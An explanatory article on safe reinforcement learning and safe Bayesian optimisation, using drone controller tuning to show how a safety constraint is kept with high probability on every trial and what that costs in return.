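# Constrained reinforcement learning with a safety constraint that must hold on every trial with high probability

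## Learning by trial when a bad trial does damage

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts its actions to score better. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on the program's behaviour. In the strict form, these limits also apply during learning, so every trial must be safe. Because the outcome of an untried action is uncertain, the requirement is usually that the whole run of trials be safe with a stated probability, such as 95 or 99 per cent. This requirement makes sense wherever trials could break equipment or harm patients.

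Tuning a drone's position controller by flying the drone is a typical case. The controller is a small program that compares the drone's position with where it should be at that moment (the reference) and tilts the drone to correct the error. Two numbers, called gains, set its response. One determines how far the drone tilts for each metre of error, and the other determines how strongly its speed is damped. With low gains, the drone lags. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) flew a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) around a circle on sluggish initial settings, and it fell so far behind the moving reference that it traced a smaller circle than intended. Raising the gains improves tracking, but gains that are too high amplify the noise in the position measurements, which makes the drone oscillate and may make it crash.

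Engineers handle this by making small changes between flights. The *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* for PX4, an open-source autopilot, says the default gains are set low for safety. It tells users to raise them by 20 to 30 per cent at a time, then by 5 to 10 per cent for the final adjustments, landing before each change. The guide deals with the faster inner loops that control rotation, but the dilemma is the same. It recommends setting the main gain as high as possible without causing oscillations, so the best setting is close to dangerous ones, and the engineer can only find it by moving towards them in flight.

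### Tuning as reinforcement learning

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the controller is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the system senses into what it does. The gains are the *policy parameters*, written a. For their first quadrotor tests, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used about the simplest policy that can do the job:

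$$u = k_1 (x - r) + k_2 \dot{x}$$

Here x is the position, r is the reference, ẋ is the velocity, and u is the pitch angle the controller requests. The gains are a = (k₁, k₂). A *trial* is one flight with fixed gains, and the *return* is the single score for that flight.

For a drone that has to follow a reference, the natural score is how closely it did so. One common choice is the root-mean-square tracking error with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

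$$\text{return} = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert x_k - r_k \rVert^2}$$

The sum runs over the N moments at which the system records its position, 350 in a five-second flight in the quadrotor tests. A drone that stays exactly ten centimetres off target for the whole flight scores −0.1, and a perfect flight scores 0. Because the errors are squared, a short, large excursion lowers the score more than a long, small one with the same average. Other scores are possible, and what this one leaves out matters a good deal for safety. In the 2015 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a weighted sum of squares that also penalised speed, tilt, rotation and control effort, so a violent flight lost points even if it ended in the right place.

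Two flights with the same gains rarely produce the same return. The drone starts from a slightly different spot each time, which was the main source of variation in the quadrotor tests. In other settings, gusts or bad sensor readings may also affect the return. The goal is therefore to maximise the average return over this randomness, called the *expected return* f(a). Each trial gives f(a) plus noise. The formula for f is unknown, but the engineer can choose a, fly the drone, and observe one noisy value.

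Looking for the best a in this way is *policy search*. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, classify controller tuning as episodic, model-free policy search because the score comes at the end of an episode and the search uses no equations of motion. The search treats the score as a static function of a few numbers and ignores what happens within the flight. Deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, typically takes millions of interactions with its environment. According to Stenger and colleagues, tens of trials may be enough for a standard controller structure with usually fewer than ten free parameters. However, the structure of a simple controller limits its performance, even with the best choice of its two gains.

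Some of those trials have to be *exploration*, which means flying a policy to learn about it even though another currently looks better. With a good model of the drone, most exploration wouldn't need the real hardware. The engineer could compute the best gains directly or search for them in simulation, where crashes do no damage. If the safety limits were known functions of the gains, she could also rule out unsafe settings before the first flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues had no such model for their quadrotor. The gains fed into a proprietary on-board controller whose dynamics they didn't know, with time delays they hadn't modelled. A rough model can still supply a first setting that is safe but mediocre. Certifying other settings with it would also require error margins, and the guarantee would be only as good as those margins.

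### Predicting a setting that nobody has flown

Without a model of the drone, the engineer has a handful of noisy scores and the assumption that similar gains give similar returns. *Gaussian process regression* uses both to predict the drone's performance, with error bars. It models performance directly as a function of the gains, without modeling the drone's physics.

The method treats the unknown value f(a) at each policy as a random variable, and assumes that the values at any finite collection of policies follow a joint normal distribution. The engineer's assumption about similarity enters through the *kernel* k(a, a′), which gives the covariance between the values at two policies. In the quadrotor work it was a Matérn kernel, which for a single parameter is

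$$k(a,a') = \kappa^2\left(1+\sqrt{3}\,\rho\right)e^{-\sqrt{3}\,\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{|a-a'|}{\ell}$$

The number ℓ is the *length-scale*, the yardstick for "similar": policies much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same value, and policies several ℓ apart have almost nothing to do with each other. With several parameters, each has its own length-scale. The number κ sets the expected size of the function, in that before any data the model gives a 68 per cent chance that f(a) lies between −κ and κ. (The prior average is zero by convention; one can shift the scores to fit.)

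After n trials the prediction at any policy a is again a normal distribution, the *posterior*, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a):

$$\mu(a) = \mathbf{k}(a)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$s(a) = \sqrt{k(a,a) - \mathbf{k}(a)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(a)}$$

The vector **y** holds the n measured returns. **K** is the n × n table of kernel values between the policies already flown, **k**(a) lists the kernel values between a and each of those policies, σ is the noise level, and **I** is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured returns. The expression under the square root is the prior variance κ² minus the reduction in variance at a from the trials so far.

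Suppose the engineer has made one flight and measured a return of 1, with κ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The formulas then give:

| Distance from the flown policy, in length-scales | μ(a) | s(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

Some uncertainty remains even at the flown policy, because the measurement was noisy. Two length-scales away, s(a) is back to nearly 1, its value before any data. The formula for s(a) doesn't include **y**. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the error bars therefore depend only on which policies the engineer has flown, and a surprising score doesn't widen them.

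That makes the length-scale a serious assumption. If the engineer sets it too long, s(a) is too small at untested settings, and predictions for gains that would crash the drone can look reliable. The quadrotor tests used a length-scale of 0.05 for both gains. The search range for each gain was 0.7 wide, or fourteen length-scales, so one flight gave information about only a small part of the search space. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length-scale before the first flight. People usually fit it to the scores as they arrive, but error bars fitted that way may not contain the true function, and the safety argument depends on the error bars containing it.

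### Why ordinary exploration crashes the drone

An engineer with such a model and no worries about hardware would run *Bayesian optimisation*. She fits the Gaussian process to the trials so far, uses it to choose the next policy, flies that policy, and fits again. One standard rule for the choice, GP-UCB (the letters stand for upper confidence bound), picks the policy with the largest value of

$$\mu(a) + \beta\, s(a)$$

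where β is a positive number that sets how much weight uncertainty gets. A policy can win because it looks good, or because so little is known about it that it might be good.

At the start, little is known about any policy, so s(a) determines which one is tried next, and s(a) is largest far from anything the engineer has flown. In their 2015 quadrotor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues started from known stable gains of (−0.4, −0.4) and let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1. They report that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would begin at (0.1, 0.1), the far corner of that range, where the controller is unstable. The example is somewhat contrived, since they deliberately included positive gains, knowing that these cause crashes. But the problem doesn't depend on that choice, because the most informative trial tends to lie far from the current controller, where nobody has any reason to expect stability.

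In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) found that GP-UCB also violated safety thresholds outside robotics. In one test, different algorithms recommended films one after another from a ratings dataset, with the safety threshold set at the average rating. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black* and *A Close Shave*, but its fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. In a second test, the trials were electrode settings for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats, where a bad setting is often painful, and GP-UCB again fell below the threshold quickly.

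Older tuning methods that follow an estimated gradient run into this problem less often, because they change the parameters in small steps and tend to stay near controllers that work. However, they need more flights, because estimating a gradient from noisy scores takes repeated trials of nearly identical settings. They also stop at the nearest local optimum, which may be a poor one.

### A safe result and a safe search

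Damage during learning would not be a problem if only the finished controller had to be safe. An engineer with plenty of spare drones could try any settings, note which ones caused crashes, and deliver the best of the others. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams published one such method in 2014. It maximises an unknown function subject to an unknown constraint, and it may evaluate policies that violate the constraint while searching for one that satisfies it. These violations are useful data because they help locate the constraint's boundary.

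When every trial has to meet the constraint, the engineer can't learn where the boundary is by crossing it. She has to infer from safe flights alone that the next one will also be safe. This has two consequences that the other version of the problem doesn't share. The search needs a starting policy already known to be safe, because without data there is nothing to infer from. And the best policy overall may be out of reach, even if it is safe itself, because no chain of safe trials connects it to the start. On the artificial test functions of Sui and colleagues, GP-UCB found higher peaks than the best value reachable by safe steps, but it took some unsafe samples.

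### Where the formulation came from

Bayesian optimisation goes back at least to Harold Kushner's work in 1964. According to Stenger and colleagues, it was first used on a robot in 2007, to tune the gait of a walking machine. The requirement that every trial be safe came later, and in 2015 Sui and colleagues stated it as maximising an unknown reward from noisy samples while keeping the true reward of every sampled decision at or above a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, samples only decisions that its confidence bounds certify as safe. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, studied safe exploration without trying to find a maximum, and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure.

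In this first version safety meant a minimum level of performance, and Berkenkamp and colleagues kept this definition when they used SafeOpt on a quadrotor later in 2015, work that Stenger and colleagues credit with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. Berkenkamp's team reasoned that an unstable drone scores badly over a long enough flight, so requiring a minimum score should prevent instability. This worked for their original score, which penalised violent motion, but failed when they changed the score to tracking error alone. Very aggressive gains track well on average right up to the point of failure, so they met the minimum score, and the team had to abort the run after a serious crash.

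The 2016 paper therefore measures performance and safety separately. The expected return f(a) measures how well the drone tracks. One or more constraint functions g(a), each with its own noisy measurement in every trial, measure safety for the given system, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight or how far the fastest rotation stayed below a limit. A policy is safe when every constraint function is zero or above. Berkenkamp and colleagues require that, with high probability, every policy tried over the entire sequence of experiments is safe.

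## Writing the problem down: what must hold, and with what probability

The engineer wants the best gains that are safe, and she wants every flight on the way to finding them to be safe as well. Berkenkamp and colleagues state the first part as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(a) \ge 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, q$$

𝒜 is the set of policies open to the search, such as a rectangle of values for two gains, and q is the number of safety constraints. The second part concerns the search itself:

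$$\Pr\big(g_i(a_n) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i = 1,\dots,q \text{ and all } n \ge 1\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here a_n is the policy flown in trial n. The probability is that every constraint holds in every trial, so a single unsafe policy counts as a failure. The engineer will accept a failure with probability at most δ.

For a given policy, g_i(a) ≥ 0 is simply true or false. Chance comes in through a_n, because she picks each policy using noisy measurements from earlier flights, and unlucky measurements can make an unsafe policy look safe. Each flight returns q + 1 of these measurements, one for the return and one for each constraint:

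$$\hat f(a_n) = f(a_n) + \varepsilon_{0,n}, \qquad \hat g_i(a_n) = g_i(a_n) + \varepsilon_{i,n}$$

The errors ε have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian with noise level σ, so large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of that scale. A gust that worsens the tracking will probably also make the drone rotate faster, so the errors within one flight may be correlated. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out of their analysis.

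The search needs a safe starting point, so the formulation includes an initial safe set S₀ of one or more policies that satisfy every constraint. The proof assumes that S₀ is safe. δ therefore doesn't include the chance that this assumption is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the starting gains are unsafe. The search is guaranteed to find only the best policy in the safely reachable set (the policies that safe steps from S₀ can reach), which may be worse than the maximum in the first formula.

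### From a physical limit to a constraint function

A constraint function has to reduce a whole flight to one number that is negative if anything went wrong. For an obstacle, that number can be the smallest distance between the drone and the obstacle at any moment k of the flight. An engineer who wants half a metre of clearance subtracts 0.5:

$$g_1(a) = \min_k d_k - 0.5$$

For oscillation, Berkenkamp and colleagues limit the drone's peak angular velocity ω, in radians per second:

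$$g_2(a) = 0.5 - \max_k |\omega_k|$$

A flight that peaks at 0.42 scores 0.08 and one that peaks at 0.55 scores −0.05. Both formulas use the worst moment of the flight, because an average would let four calm seconds offset a violent half-second. They also give a margin rather than only a pass or fail. If the score falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.03 as the gains rise, the engineer can see that the flights are nearing the limit while every one is still safe.

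Adding or subtracting a constant puts any limit into the form g(a) ≥ 0. The minimum-performance rule of Sui and colleagues is the case g(a) = f(a) − h, where h is the lowest acceptable return. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) still uses this single constraint for controller tuning. It is enough when dangerous controllers also score badly, but whether they do depends on how the score is defined, as the quadrotor crash showed.

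### One trial or all of them

Suppose that each of 100 trials has an independent 1 per cent risk of being unsafe. The probability of at least one unsafe trial is then

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%$$

A limit on the risk of each trial is much weaker than a joint guarantee that the constraint holds on every trial. We can still derive the joint guarantee from per-trial limits using Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Keeping each trial's risk below 0.05 per cent is therefore enough to keep the risk of any violation over 100 trials below 5 per cent.

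Trials in a real tuning run aren't independent. The engineer chooses them all with the same model, so an error in its description of the drone may cause several trials to fail. If each trial has exactly a 1 per cent risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 100 trials ranges from 1 per cent, if the trials always fail all together or not at all, to 100 per cent, if exactly one trial always fails.

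The joint guarantee of Berkenkamp and colleagues holds for all n ≥ 1, however many trials are run. That would be impossible if every trial carried the same independent risk. It works because the safety of all the trials follows from a single event, that the true constraint functions lie inside their confidence bounds at every policy and every stage of the search. If they do, every certified policy is safe, however many the engineer flies. This guarantee requires wider bounds, and δ determines how wide. In practice people often keep the scaling factor β constant, which, according to Berkenkamp and colleagues, roughly amounts to limiting the risk per trial.

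A per-trial limit can be reasonable where a violation does little harm. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) rules out a fuel setting if the model predicts more than a 5 per cent chance that it breaks any of the constraints. Most settings will be well below this limit. But if 20 settings were at the limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 64 per cent.

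Another option is to limit the share of trials that go wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) requires

$$\Pr\big(\text{share of unsafe trials} \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With α = 0, this is again the joint guarantee for a fixed number of trials. With α = 0.05, it allows five unsafe trials in a hundred, which is too many if one of them could destroy your only drone. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) controls the same quantity and cautions that limiting the violation rate is insufficient for most high-risk applications, including medicine. Counting violations also ignores their size. *VABO* (2021) replaces the count with a budget, and larger violations use up more of it. A budget of zero gives something close to safe Bayesian optimisation, while an unlimited budget gives ordinary constrained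 Bayesian optimisation, where only the final policy matters.

### What the noise is made of

The formal statement is about g(a). Whether a safe g(a) means that each of the drone's flights is safe depends on where the errors ε come from.

Two flights with the same gains may be physically identical and differ only in their sensor readings. For example, the drone peaks at 0.45 radians per second both times, but a poor gyroscope reads 0.43 on the first flight and 0.48 on the second. In this case g(a) = 0.05 on every flight, and any trial with g(a) ≥ 0 is safe, although the noise can mislead the engineer about the value of g(a).

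Or the flights themselves may differ, because of gusts or different starting positions. Then g(a) is an average over possible flights, and half of them may be worse than the average. Suppose the margin is normally distributed across flights, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The limit is then one standard deviation below the mean, and 15.9 per cent of flights break it. Over 30 such flights, the chance of at least one violation is 99.4 per cent, even though every policy satisfies g(a) ≥ 0 and the joint guarantee holds throughout. A policy with a mean margin of exactly zero also counts as safe, and it breaks the limit on half of its flights on average.

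The quadrotor experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues were mostly of this second kind, since the drone's starting position varied. Their constraint therefore applies to a policy's peak rotation rate averaged over flights. This is less of a concern here because they chose the limit of 0.5 radians per second as a sign of unsafe oscillation, and a drone that slightly exceeds it on one flight won't necessarily crash. If the constraint were meant to keep the drone away from an obstacle, and the limit had no clearance built in, a policy that met it only on average would collide on some flights.

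Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that most safe algorithms assume sub-Gaussian noise of the same size at every policy, which is false in many applications. They derive confidence bounds that also hold for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that changes with the policy. With these bounds, the engineer is more likely to be right about g(a). But if g(a) is a mean, individual flights still vary around it, so a flight can violate the constraint even when the mean satisfies it.

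Choosing a different g fixes this. Let G be the margin in a single flight with policy a, and let p_max be the share of flights that may break the limit. One option is to define g(a) as the p_max quantile of G, the value below which a share p_max of flights fall. If the margins are normally distributed, this is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For p_max = 5 per cent the multiple is 1.645, so with a standard deviation of 0.05 the mean margin must be at least 0.082. To use this formula, the engineer has to know the standard deviation, which may well grow as the gains do. Otherwise she has to fly the same policy many times to estimate the quantile directly.

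The other choice is to work with the violation probability:

$$g(a) = p_{\max} - \Pr(G < 0 \mid a)$$

This fits the original formulation exactly. She records p_max after a safe flight and p_max − 1 after a violation, and these values average to g(a) over many flights. The errors are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. But a narrow escape and a comfortable flight now give the same number, so she can no longer see the margin shrinking before a violation. Clean flights are also weak evidence, because with no other assumptions it takes about 300 of them with a single policy to rule out a 1 per cent violation probability at 95 per cent confidence.

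The theory that Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers a constraint built from a yes-or-no indicator of whether the whole episode was safe. When they used this constraint to train neural-network policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They switched to a cost that accumulates over the episode and rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

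They also keep two probabilities apart that are easy to run together. One is the share of episodes in which an acceptable policy may fail. The other is the chance that the learner's estimates mislead it into an unacceptable policy, which their proof adds up over the updates: 100 updates at 0.05 per cent each give 5 per cent. (The theorem keeps the constraint within a tolerance rather than exactly, and their experiments used fewer episodes per update than it requires.) For the engineer with the drone, the two combine as follows. With probability at most δ, she flies some policy whose violation probability exceeds p_max. Otherwise each of her M flights breaks the limit with probability at most p_max. By Boole's inequality,

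$$\Pr(\text{at least one flight breaks the limit}) \le \delta + M\,p_{\max}$$

With δ = 1 per cent, p_max = 0.1 per cent and 30 flights, the total is at most 4 per cent. If she had left p_max at 5 per cent, the bound would exceed 100 per cent and be useless, however small she made δ.

### What δ is a probability of

The meaning of a 5 per cent probability depends on what is treated as random. In the analysis of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the drone is fixed and the data are random. If the engineer repeated the whole tuning run on the same drone, from the same starting gains, with new noise each time, at most a share δ of the runs would include an unsafe policy. This *frequentist* reading makes no assumption about how likely different drones are. The guarantee holds for any constraint functions whose roughness stays within the norm bound B, even if an adversary chose them.

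Under the *Bayesian* reading, the drone is random too. The engineer treats its constraint functions as a draw from the Gaussian process prior, and δ is the share of runs that fail when each run has a newly drawn drone and new noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that similar results hold in this setting. But the failures may not be spread evenly across drones. With δ = 1 per cent, one drone in a hundred could fail in every run while the rest never fail, and the guarantee would still hold. The frequentist version rules this out for all drones that satisfy the norm bound, because it applies to each of them separately.

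The drawback is having to know B, which nobody can measure directly on a drone. The Bayesian version instead requires a prior that matches the drones encountered in practice. A manufacturer with tuning records from thousands of units could plausibly supply such a prior, but a laboratory with a single prototype would be guessing in both versions.

The 5 per cent in the engine calibration is a third quantity, the Bayesian probability that one particular setting violates the constraints given the measurements so far. Most people would want this number just before starting the engine. A frequentist δ describes how often the whole procedure goes wrong, so after ten flights it isn't the probability that the eleventh policy is unsafe.

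### Other ways to write the constraint

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning starts from what happens within a run. Let x_k be the state of the system at moment k (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt), u_k the action the policy takes, and N the number of moments in a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of limiting what a policy may do over these moments. The formulas define which policies are acceptable, but not whether the policies tried during learning must also be acceptable. Researchers' habits on that differ between formulations.

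**Expected cost.** In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each moment has a cost c, and the average total must stay within a budget C:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le C$$

Often later costs count for less. This constraint has the same mathematical form as the return, so one can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and use standard algorithms, which is a large part of why it is popular. It suits costs that add up and average out, such as energy or wear, but it is a loose safety limit. If the cost is 1 for every moment in an unsafe state and C = 1, the constraint allows a policy that is unsafe for one moment in every run, or one that is safe in 99 runs and unsafe for 100 moments in the next. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to the first case, since even one collision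 is unacceptable for a self-driving car. Guarantees of safety during learning are also rare for this formulation. Among the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for it, they credit only one, DOPE, with such a guarantee.

**Chance constraints on trajectories.** Charnes and Cooper introduced constraints that must hold with a given probability in 1959. Applied to a run, the requirement is that the system stay in a safe set 𝒮 from beginning to end:

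$$\Pr\big(x_k \in \mathcal{S} \ \text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,N\big) \ge 1 - p_{\max}$$

This is known in the literature as a *joint* chance constraint because it covers all the moments of one run together, whereas the joint guarantee covers all trials together. The chance constraint is the natural choice when any excursion is a failure, as with a collision. It permits a share p_max of runs to fail, regardless of how badly they fail.

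An expected-cost constraint can enforce the chance constraint if the budget is small enough. By Boole's inequality, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most the expected number of unsafe moments, so a budget of p_max unsafe moments per run is sufficient. For p_max = 5 per cent and 350 moments, the system must on average be safe 99.986 per cent of the time. A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed this budget, because one bad run usually contains many unsafe moments. For example, a policy that loses control in 1 per cent of runs, for 100 moments each time, meets the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe moments is 1, twenty times the budget. Chen and colleagues prove that using the stricter constraint lowers the best achievable return by at most about λ p_max over long runs, where λ is the rate at which return rises as the cost constraint loosens. The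 proof assumes a policy class flexible enough to represent any policy, and a controller with two gains does not meet that condition.

**Tail risk.** A constraint on *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) limits the average loss in the worst runs. If Z is the loss in one run and η the share of runs that count as the worst, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\eta(Z) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - t,\, 0)\big] \right\} \le C$$

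For a continuous distribution, the minimising t is the loss that only a share η of runs exceed, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. With η = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as η approaches zero it approaches the worst case. CVaR is most useful when failures vary in severity and the severe ones matter most, as with money or a dose of radiation. It still permits individual runs beyond the limit, provided that the average over the tail stays within it. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual moments within a run, and aims to catch a terrible moment that the run's total can hide among many good ones.

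**Almost-sure constraints.** The strictest formulation requires the limit to hold with probability 1, either for the total cost of a run or at every moment:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k) \le C\big) = 1 \quad \text{for all } k$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how a hard limit differs from a limit on expected cost. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. With a hard limit of five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always five. With an expected limit of five, the policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same reward on average, but does ten or more units of damage in 16 per cent of episodes.

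An almost-sure constraint allows failures only on a set of outcomes with probability zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where such limits apply at every step, even during learning. Wachi and colleagues find that most algorithms for the step-by-step version have guarantees during training, but add that stricter constraints usually mean a lower return. Data alone can't establish a probability of exactly 1, since any number of runs without a failure is compatible with a tiny risk. The engineer also needs a fact from outside the data, such as a firm upper limit on wind speed.

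Each of these requirements can take the place of g(a) ≥ 0 in the formal problem, with the joint guarantee over trials on top, provided that she can estimate the new g from her flights. Using the single-flight margin G from before, with a normal spread of 0.05, one can work out how large the average margin must be to satisfy each of them:

| Requirement on the margin G | Smallest mean margin that passes | Flights that still break the limit |
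|---|---|---|
| Mean at least zero (expected cost) | 0 | 50% |
| At most 5% of flights below zero (chance constraint) | 0.082 | 5% |
| Worst 5% of flights average at least zero (CVaR) | 0.103 | 2% |
| Every flight at least zero (almost sure) | No margin is large enough | None |

No finite margin is enough in the last row because a normal distribution has no lower bound. Real gusts and starting offsets are bounded, so some finite margin would be enough for a real drone. If the only noise is sensor error, the true margin doesn't vary, and a mean margin of zero satisfies all four.

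## Why noisy trials set return against safety

If the engineer knew the constraint function g, every safe gain would be open to her, and only the return would matter.

In practice she measures g with noise, so she knows each value only to within a margin w. To keep the joint guarantee, she may fly a gain only if its lower bound, the estimate minus w, is non-negative. Suppose a gain has a true g(a) of 0.05 and w is 0.074. The gain is safe, but she may not fly it unless noise raises the estimate to at least 0.074. The rule likewise excludes other safe gains near the limit.

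If the best gain lies well inside the safe region, she can eventually certify it, and the strip doesn't reduce her return. If it lies on the edge, she has to settle for a gain on the inner side of the strip, which lowers her return by roughly w times the rate at which the return rises as the constraint loosens.

When a safety constraint changes which gain is best, the best safe gain usually lies on the edge of the safe region. If it were inside the region, small changes in any direction would also be safe, and none would improve the return, so it would be a local peak of the return even without the constraint. If the return has only one peak, removing the constraint would then not change which gain is best.

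Berkenkamp and colleagues applied their rotation limit of 0.5 radians per second to a quadrotor following a one-metre jump in its reference. This manoeuvre is difficult to fly at rotation rates below 0.4 radians per second, which left little room under the limit. The constraint function was therefore typically below 0.1, the noise level they assumed for a single measurement of it.

### One gain and 64 trials

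A made-up example with a single gain puts numbers on this. The return is f(a) = a and the constraint is g(a) = 0.8 − a, so the best safe gain is 0.8. The engineer knows neither formula. She knows that a = 0.2 is safe, that the noise level is σ = 0.1, and that g changes by at most L = 2 per unit of gain. (The true rate is 1, so her assumption is cautious.)

She splits her trials into K batches of n and flies a single gain throughout each batch. She then averages the batch's measurements of g and subtracts a margin w to get a lower bound on g at that gain. Since g can't fall by more than 2 per unit of gain, a lower bound of 0.4 certifies every gain up to 0.2 higher. She flies the next batch at the highest gain she has certified.

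The margin has to cover the error in the average. For sub-Gaussian noise,

$$\Pr(\text{average of } n \text{ errors} \ge w) \le e^{-n w^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Only overestimates of g are dangerous, so she needs to bound the error on one side only. She allows each batch a failure probability of δ/K, which by Boole's inequality keeps the total below δ, and solves for w:

$$w = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

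Suppose the measured averages happen to equal the true values. Each batch then takes her from gain a to

$$a + \frac{(0.8 - a) - w}{2}$$

This halves her distance to 0.8 − w, the highest gain she could ever certify with this margin. The distance was 0.6 − w at the start, so after K batches the return she has lost, compared with the best safe gain, is

$$w + \frac{0.6 - w}{2^K}$$

With 64 trials, four batches and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.074. She moves from 0.2 to 0.463, 0.595, 0.660 and finally 0.693, and loses 0.107. The margin accounts for 0.074 of that loss, and the other 0.033 is distance she had no batches left to cover. Other ways of splitting the same 64 trials give:

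| Batches K | Trials per batch n | Margin w | Distance not covered | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.170 |

Requiring more confidence lowers the return. With four batches, reducing the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the loss in return from 0.107 to 0.133. This increase is modest for a fiftyfold reduction in δ because the margin depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm. But δ = 0 would need an infinite margin, so she would never leave the starting gain.

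Noise makes the safety constraint reduce the return much more here. If the measurements were exact, w would be zero and each trial would halve the remaining distance, so after ten trials she would be within 0.0006 of the best safe gain. With noise, she still loses 0.058 after 256 trials split into eight batches, the best choice among powers of two. Her caution about the slope also adds to the loss. If she knew that g falls by at most 1 per unit, she could run all 64 trials at the starting gain, make one jump to 0.8 − w, and lose only 0.031.

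### Measuring better here or moving further

Each trial in the example can either repeat the current gain, which narrows the margin there, or test a higher gain, which moves closer to the limit. Both draw on the same budget of trials, so the loss in the table falls and then rises as the number of batches increases. A single batch gives a very precise measurement far from the limit, while sixteen batches cover almost the whole distance but leave a margin so wide that much of the gain is lost.

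Several algorithms first learn which actions are safe, then seek high return. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use a first phase to estimate which actions are safe, then switch to the GP-UCB rule. Their earlier algorithm for linear problems, Safe-LUCB, starts with random actions from a small set that is safe under any parameters they consider possible. In one of their simulations, lost return grew much faster without this first phase.

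Finding the safety threshold takes trials beyond those needed to find the best policy. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) considers a learner that compares several options, each with an adjustable level that must stay safe, and derives a lower bound on the number of trials that any algorithm in a broad class needs. Part of the bound comes from having to show that the other options are worse, as in problems without safety constraints. Another part comes from having to learn where the safety threshold lies, and it remains even when an oracle tells the algorithm which levels it may try.

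### How much return the margin costs in theory

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) analyses how a safety constraint reduces return when both the return and the constraint are linear in the action. It measures the loss as *regret*, the total return lost over T trials compared with choosing the best safe action every time. An ordinary optimistic algorithm can always choose the best action, but a safe one must choose from an inner approximation of the safe set, which may exclude that action. The paper calls the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

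How much return the learner loses to the safety constraint depends on the *safety gap* Δ, which is how far the best safe action falls below the safety limit. If Δ is positive and the learner knows it, an initial exploration phase of length proportional to 1/Δ² (up to logarithms) is enough to certify that the best action is safe. After that, the constraint no longer reduces return, and regret over T trials grows like √T, as it would without the constraint. If Δ is zero, no exploration phase of reasonable length is sure to certify the best action, and the regret bound from Amani and colleagues grows like T^(2/3). Over a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The larger figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, and Amani and colleagues leave open whether another could do better.

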